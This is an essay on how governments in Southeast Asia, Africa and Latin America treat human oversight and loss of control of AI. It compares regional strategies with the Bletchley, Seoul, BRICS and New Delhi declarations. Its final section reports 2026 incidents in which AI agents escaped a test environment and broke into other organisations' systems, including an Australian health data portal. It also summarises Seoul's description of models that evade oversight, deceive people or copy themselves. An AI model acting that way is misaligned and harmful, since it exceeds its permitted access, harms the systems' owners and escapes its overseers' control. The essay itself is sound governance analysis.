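Four cases cannot show what most countries in the three regions do. The broadest comparison, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) from the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, covers 138 countries and jurisdictions. One of the 19 subjects it scores is "human oversight and determination", UNESCO's name for the principle. For each subject, researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions, and work by non-state actors such as universities, companies and civil society groups.

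The Netherlands came first in that edition, and most countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia scored far below the European leaders. The evidence runs only to November 2023, a month after the Santiago Declaration and before ASEAN's Guide, the African strategy, Vietnam's law and Peru's regulation existed. The scores therefore cannot show whether the regional texts changed anything, though they are a useful baseline for a later edition.

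A low score may mean that a government has done nothing about oversight, or that researchers found few public documents in a country that publishes little. A high score can rest on a published framework and an active university centre, which count as evidence of commitment but do not show whether a recruiter has ever overruled the software.

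## Do these texts put development and sovereignty before loss of control?

Several commentators describe AI policy in the Global South as development-first. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai uses that phrase as a heading in its case study of India's February 2026 AI summit. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the summit, says that earlier summits in Britain, South Korea and France stressed the risks of the most advanced models, while India "widened the lens" to growth and inclusion. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) finds that recent African policies share a considerable emphasis on what AI could do for the continent's economic and social problems.

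Officials use the same language. In a keynote to a G20 meeting on AI in Africa, the African Union presented its strategy as a way to make AI serve "our development priorities" while protecting citizens' rights and dignity.

These governments wrote more about growth and independence than about losing control of AI, as anyone would expect from regions short of computers, money and trained staff. A stronger claim is that they knew experts feared a loss of control, decided that development and sovereignty mattered more, and so left the danger out or played it down. This would be a serious criticism, and it needs evidence that they made that choice.

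### What the regional clauses show

The regional texts give some support to the view that development and sovereignty come before loss of control. None has a rule against loss of control. The African Union's one recommendation on existential risk concerns diplomacy, and ASEAN's Expanded Guide refers to alignment research but gives no instruction to act on it. The African strategy and the Montevideo declaration, at least, give more attention to sovereignty.

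No clause in these texts ranks development and sovereignty against loss of control. A ranking would be, for example, a rule that a safety measure must give way if it slows investment, or that a locally built system needs fewer checks than a foreign one. The closest is the Santiago instruction to balance the control of risks against something it does not name, which puts neither first. The African strategy's proposed ethics board would even slow ambitious local projects. Resolution 473 goes further toward restraint by calling for meaningful human control, but the African Commission consists of independent experts, so the resolution is weak evidence of what governments wanted.

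The clauses therefore confirm the mild version of the claim but leave the strong version open, because a text can omit a subject out of indifference, ignorance or a decision to address it elsewhere. Other documents the same governments signed help distinguish these explanations.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023, just over a week after the Santiago meeting. In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union treated loss of control and human oversight of AI already in use as separate problems. They agreed that substantial risks may arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, partly because nobody fully understands what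 those models can do. A separate paragraph, on AI already used in areas such as housing, jobs and justice, lists "appropriate human oversight" among the matters governments need to address.

Eight of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration came from the three regions. Brazil and Chile had just signed the Santiago Declaration, which omits loss of control, so their governments must have known about the issue when they agreed to that text. Three of ASEAN's ten members had already accepted the Bletchley wording when ASEAN endorsed its Guide three months after Bletchley.

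Ministers went further in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, issued at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and said a model might do this by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. This describes active loss of control without using the term, and it includes the mechanisms that ASEAN's Expanded Guide leaves out. The ministers also acknowledged that they must prevent "misalignment", and they wanted developers and deployers to build in the capacity for meaningful human oversight.

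Mexico joined this statement, but Brazil did not. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined it two months before the African Union adopted a strategy whose safety chapter is mostly about hackers and data breaches. At least three African governments therefore had better wording available.

These signatures are clearer evidence of awareness than of commitment. Neither text is binding, and a small ministry could sign both without changing anything at home. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries first agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, but the ministers promised only to work on proposals before the next summit. They also accepted a role in external testing of models developed in their own jurisdictions, which requires little of a country where nobody develops such models.

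Only nine governments in these regions were involved across both summits: Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The same nine nominated experts to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues. As far as these records show, familiarity with loss of control is concentrated in this small group of states.

Africa's governments later connected themselves to this work as a group. The preamble of *The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in Kigali in April 2025, has "regard to the foundational outcomes" of the summits at Bletchley, in Seoul and in Paris. This wording does not commit the signatories to follow those outcomes. According to Yilma and Wodajo, the African Union and almost all its member states signed the declaration. It also endorses an African scientific panel on AI, whose tasks would include promoting research on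 risks. Yilma and Wodajo see little new in the panel, because United Nations members had already agreed to create a global one with a similar role.

### Paris, BRICS and New Delhi

After Seoul, the AI summits focused less on loss of control. In Paris in February 2025, 61 signatories, including the African Union, backed a declaration that, according to The Week, prioritised safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI.

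BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, issued its own *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that July. In it, the BRICS leaders declared that "digital sovereignty and the right to development are central" to governing AI worldwide, which is the best single quotation in support of the claim. They supported every country's right to write its own rules and build its own technology, and they wanted the United Nations at the centre of any international system.

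The statement nevertheless uses firmer language on human authority than any of the three founding regional texts. The leaders promised a relationship between people and machines "with ultimate authority and oversight from humans", and said they would give priority to human supervision. They also worried that relying too much on AI may weaken people's judgement, a concern close to automation bias, though they raised it in a passage about education.

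The strongest evidence for the claim is the leaders' clause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Under the heading of a "prudent approach", they hoped that AGI research would speed up economic growth, especially in developing countries. They warned that if a few actors held AGI, it could deepen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence". The clause does not address the possibility of a system that its owners could not control. However, the statement elsewhere refers to "immediate and long-term risks", and its promise of ultimate human authority has no exception for advanced systems.

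The BRICS AI statement has limited reach in the three regions. The leaders' declaration from the same summit, BRICS (2025), lists Bolivia, Cuba, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda and Vietnam as partner countries, but the AI statement gives the BRICS leaders' position, and partnership alone does not prove that those seven governments agreed with it.

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026) moved furthest from the Bletchley declaration. It has sections on access to AI resources, growth, security, science, social empowerment, skills and efficiency, but mentions neither human oversight nor control of AI systems. The security section favours "industry-led voluntary measures" and calls a better understanding of "potential security aspects" important. The declaration treats sovereignty as something for other countries to respect. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with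 the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. Many participants had hoped for a way for middle powers to shape AI and keep its benefits from going only to a handful of American and Chinese companies, and some left with mixed feelings.

Rich countries with frontier AI developers dropped loss of control at New Delhi as readily as AI importers did, so the summit is weak evidence that the Global South abandoned the subject once it became host. Of the 28 countries that had warned about "issues of control" at Bletchley, 26 endorsed the New Delhi text, including the United States, Britain and China. The other two, Nigeria and Türkiye, are missing from the copy that India's embassy in Belgrade published, but either may have joined since, because that copy lists 89 endorsers and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) puts the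 total at 91.

| Text | ASEAN members | African Union members | Latin America and the Caribbean | On control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Brazil, Chile | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Chile, Mexico | Models that evade human oversight |
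| BRICS, July 2025 | Indonesia | Egypt, Ethiopia, South Africa | Brazil | "Ultimate authority and oversight from humans" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, Philippines, Singapore | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania | Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Guyana, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago | Nothing |

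### Other reasons for the gap

The most obvious alternative explanation is that these regions import frontier models. American and fast-growing Chinese companies drive AI development worldwide, according to *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI development initiative* in Thailand's The Nation. A rule on how to train an advanced model safely would apply to almost nobody in Lusaka or Asunción. This explains why the regional texts contain no duties for frontier developers, but not why they give no advice to a ministry whose hospitals rely on a foreign model that starts to misbehave. In Seoul, ministers accepted a role in managing the risks from the "deployment and use" of frontier models in their own countries, and that role applies equally to countries that import the models.

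ASEAN could add that it wrote its Guide for companies that use existing tools, and that a hospital with a diagnosis aid has no reason to read about models that copy themselves. That defence is fair for the systems the Guide covers. It applies less to the African Union and the Latin American ministers, because they wrote for governments, which can regulate, negotiate and refuse to buy. Once companies start using AI agents, they also have a direct interest in the risk of losing control, since they decide what an agent can access.

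Timing partly excuses the regional texts, because agents were rare in business when ministers met in Santiago. But the Bletchley and Seoul texts show that the vocabulary for loss of control was already available, and later regional texts have not caught up. ASEAN's leaders adopted their declaration on AI for small firms in November 2026, four months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. In Asianet Newsable's account, human oversight comes last in a list of good practices.

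Popular enthusiasm for AI is a weaker explanation for why governments stressed opportunity, at least in Southeast Asia. *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021 poll of 125,000 people in 121 countries, in which only 33% of Southeast Asian respondents thought AI would mostly help their country over the next 20 years, against 39% worldwide. In Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia, more respondents were worried than optimistic, while people in Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore were more confident. The poll predates ChatGPT, and it asked about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", which may have sounded more alarming than an app.

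Summit hosts appear to have a strong influence on what declarations cover. Britain wanted a summit on frontier risk and its declaration addressed control, while India wanted one on access and its declaration left control out, though nearly the same countries signed both. Diplomats rarely refuse a non-binding declaration because of what it omits, so its contents are better evidence of the host's priorities than of any signatory's. Funders and expert partners could have a similar influence. UNESCO's support is consistent with its oversight principle appearing in the Santiago Declaration, but there is no evidence that UNESCO or anyone else kept loss of control out of the regional texts.

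For Africa, Yilma and Wodajo offer a more specific explanation. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who then chaired the African Union Commission, told the ministers about to adopt the Continental AI Strategy that it would serve as an "advocacy" instrument in negotiations on the United Nations' Global Digital Compact. The ministers then asked member states to have their diplomats in New York argue for Africa's positions. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the strategy's main aim was to add an African voice to a global framework, and that it can hardly count as a governance instrument. They concede that it is also presented, not quite coherently, as a basis for national policies.

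If they are right, the strategy partly reflects what African governments wanted from others, such as investment, computing power and a role in international decisions. That would explain why it contains little about internal office procedure, but it is more surprising that it also contains little about extreme risk. A negotiating text is a good place to list what foreign developers would owe African countries if a system escaped control, and the African Union asked for nothing of the kind.

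Finally, governments may take different risks to different forums. Singapore fits this best. It endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi texts, joined the call for binding international control of the most advanced models in September 2026, and plans to spend its ASEAN chairmanship on tools and data for smaller firms. Its ASEAN agenda therefore doesn't show that Singapore ignores loss of control. But this explanation works only for states that take part in several forums. Of the African Union's 55 members, 52 took part in neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul text. For most of them, the regional strategy was the main place to raise loss of control, so its omission there leaves a real gap.

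The evidence does not support the strong version of the claim. The governments best informed about loss of control signed explicit warnings about it when another host asked them to, and no regional text ranks control below growth. The BRICS clause on AGI comes closest to deliberately setting priorities, but most governments in the three regions did not write it. It is more accurate to say that loss of control never became a regional topic, because the few governments that followed the issue did so elsewhere.

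### Should it have been a regional topic?

Some critics of the debate on existential risk would answer no. They argue that speculation about runaway systems takes up scarce staff, money and parliamentary time while AI is already doing harm. Roupakia and colleagues cite recruitment tools that marked down CVs mentioning women's colleges, face recognition that misidentifies women and darker-skinned people more often, and social service software that excluded working-class families who had no way to contest the decision. Talk of future catastrophe also gives the companies that build the most advanced systems a privileged role as experts on the danger, which is unwelcome to countries that already depend on those companies. On this view, the BRICS leaders were right to ask who would own AGI.

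The opposing argument is that dependence on imported models is a reason to give loss of control higher priority. A country that imports its models does not see how developers train and test them, cannot repair them, and learns about a hidden fault when the developer chooses to report it. If such a model began to evade its operators, the importer would suffer the effects and have fewer means to respond than the developer's home country. Poverty and distance from Silicon Valley would not protect it, because AI agents work over the internet.

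Neither argument is decisive alone. The first depends on loss of control being unlikely or distant, which experts disagree about. The second shows that these countries are exposed to the risk, but not that a regional text could reduce it. A paragraph about evasion would not have let the African Union inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, but it could have prepared member states to ask for prompt notice of incidents and to keep essential services running if they had to disconnect a model quickly.

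Others argue that these concerns do not compete, and they are largely right about institutions. A regulator with engineers, access to logs and the power to halt a system can deal with a biased recruitment tool today and would also be useful in a worse emergency. In a single set of recommendations for ASEAN, Roupakia and colleagues call for less reliance on foreign systems, independent oversight bodies with enforcement powers, and a human in the loop for consequential decisions by public bodies. They also found that, as of March 2025, mechanisms for "overriding, repairing, or decommissioning problematic systems" were still undeveloped in the region's AI policies. Such mechanisms would help both an applicant rejected by faulty software and a ministry facing a runaway agent.

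Development and sovereignty still compete somewhat with preventing loss of control. Testing advanced models for deception requires specialists whom a small data protection authority would rather assign to complaints. The conflict over speed is harder to resolve, because a government that encourages firms to adopt AI agents quickly also increases the number of places where an agent could do damage. The regional texts promote adoption without discussing this trade-off.

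### Who can switch off a model hosted abroad?

Governments in these regions do write about control, in the sense of who directs the technology. In November 2026, President Marcos of the Philippines said, "We do not accept that ASEAN should just be customers to the AI revolution," according to the Daily Tribune's *Philippines Advances Digital Trade and Energy Cooperation Under ASEAN Chairship* (2026). After a meeting in Hanoi in January 2026, Japan's communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, reported that many Southeast Asian countries wanted to avoid "excessive reliance on foreign systems".

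Whether this kind of sovereignty also lets a country stop an AI system depends on where the system runs and who operates it.

| Situation | What the country can do by itself | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry rents access to a model in a foreign data centre | Cancel its access or block the connection | Repair the model, halt it for other users, or keep it running if the company withdraws it |
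| A ministry runs a downloaded model on its own servers | Switch off its copy, or keep it running whatever the developer wants | Recall the copies that other people hold |
| A foreign company's agent enters the country's systems uninvited | Disconnect the affected systems and close the gap | Stop the agent at its source, or see its full record without the company's help |

If the welfare office's software depends on a rented foreign model, the ministry can cut the connection in minutes, but payments may stop as well. Without a back-up system or staff who can still do the work by hand, the ministry cannot realistically cut the connection, and a better contract would not change that.

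Sovereignty mostly protects against a foreign company or government switching the system off, which is the reverse of losing control of it. A local model removes that threat and lets local staff inspect and halt the system. These benefits justify much of the interest in sovereign AI as a safety measure.

The gains are smaller where ownership is partial. The Nation reports that Japan has agreed to help Cambodia develop a large language model in Khmer, as part of a programme to build native-language AI for Southeast Asia. Cambodia would depend less on American and Chinese models but somewhat more on Japan. Control over retraining or withdrawing the finished model would matter more to Cambodia's regulators than the model's language, but the article does not specify who would have that control.

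National ownership can also weaken oversight. According to Yilma and Wodajo, Ethiopia's AI Institute has a mandate to develop and market AI products, draft national policy and law, and regulate private companies' AI research and development. This gives the country a capable institution, but the institute competes with the companies it regulates. If one of its own products failed, the officials best able to halt it would be the ones who had built it.

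Sovereign models are no defence against an uninvited agent. A country could own every system its ministries use and still suffer an intrusion by software running elsewhere. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make this harder to prevent, as Singapore's senior minister of state Tan Kiat How warned parliament in October 2026. They are the cheapest route to sovereignty for a country with little money, but their low cost also makes them available to attackers, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public.

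### The incidents of 2026

Real cases of AI agents entering systems uninvited emerged in 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to complete a task. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered his government's health data portal in June, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google said their AI had also hacked other organisations.

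Nothing in these accounts suggests that the companies could not regain control, so the incidents do not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control. They do match much of what ministers had described in Seoul, namely systems that get around safeguards and act without permission. The Australian case also shows how little those ministers had secured for themselves. The agent read non-public files, and the Australian government learned of it three months later, according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell the authorities, and both would welcome laws requiring it.

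Singapore's response is the best documented among governments in the three regions. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told parliament that as of 6 October government agencies had received no reports of such attacks, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies*. She also took a position on extreme risk that no regional text takes. She said Singapore would neither dismiss "catastrophic" or "extinction-level" risks nor assume that every scenario will come true. It would watch the evidence, build the skills to understand advanced systems and work with other countries on severe risks.

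Teo decided against forcing developers to give the government access to their models. She argued that access alone may not reveal the risks and that a rigid rule could lead companies to share less. This is a reasonable worry for a small state dealing with much larger firms, though the decision leaves Singapore reliant on their goodwill. She was more concrete about how the public service will use agents. Agencies will weigh the sensitivity of the data, the actions the agent may take, how severe a harm could be and whether anyone can remedy it. ASEAN's method already included severity and reversibility. The permitted actions are a useful addition because an agency can restrict them beforehand more easily than the other factors.

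A week later K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and other firms for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong. The companies showed "an attitude of cooperation", and the talks continued. Singapore's existing law requires organisations to report data leaks that affect 500 or more people, but that rule would not apply if an agent copied only spending statistics, the type of file the intruder reached in Australia.

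ASEAN had no joint answer at that point. Asked whether its members were coordinating their responses to rogue agents, Shanmugam said ministers and officials from the bloc had spoken at a closed meeting with industry, that each country was focused on its own issues, and that "ASEAN collectively has some work to do". On the same day, 13 October, ASEAN members and the United States held their regular dialogue on cyber policy in Singapore. *الحوار السابع للسياسات السيبرانية بين الولايات المتحدة و(آسيان)* (2026), an Arabic report by Sada El-Balad, describes a joint statement that refers to new risks from malicious activity exploiting emerging technologies, and to information sharing between national emergency teams. The report does not mention AI agents, and "malicious activity" does not easily describe an intrusion that the developer never intended.

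The planned ASEAN AI Safety Network would be a natural place to share alerts. In January, before the agents' intrusions came to light, Malaysia's digital minister described its purpose in general terms as addressing "risks and misuse", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). ASEAN's partnership with Japan, announced in November, may produce something more specific. At the same round of summits, the United States, an exporter of AI, added to the importing countries' own pressure to put growth first. Donald Trump told ASEAN's leaders that what he calls super intelligence could outdo the Industrial Revolution as a source of growth, and that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot", according to HeadTopics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles*.

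The Latin American ministers met in Santo Domingo in June, before the first disclosures, so their declaration could not have responded to them. In Africa, iAfrica published a proposal for authority maps that cites the Hugging Face attack, but it is one writer's idea and does not show how the African Union viewed the incident. Two of the leading developers have said they would accept a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents. Governments in either region could ask for that duty as a bloc, even without owning a frontier model.
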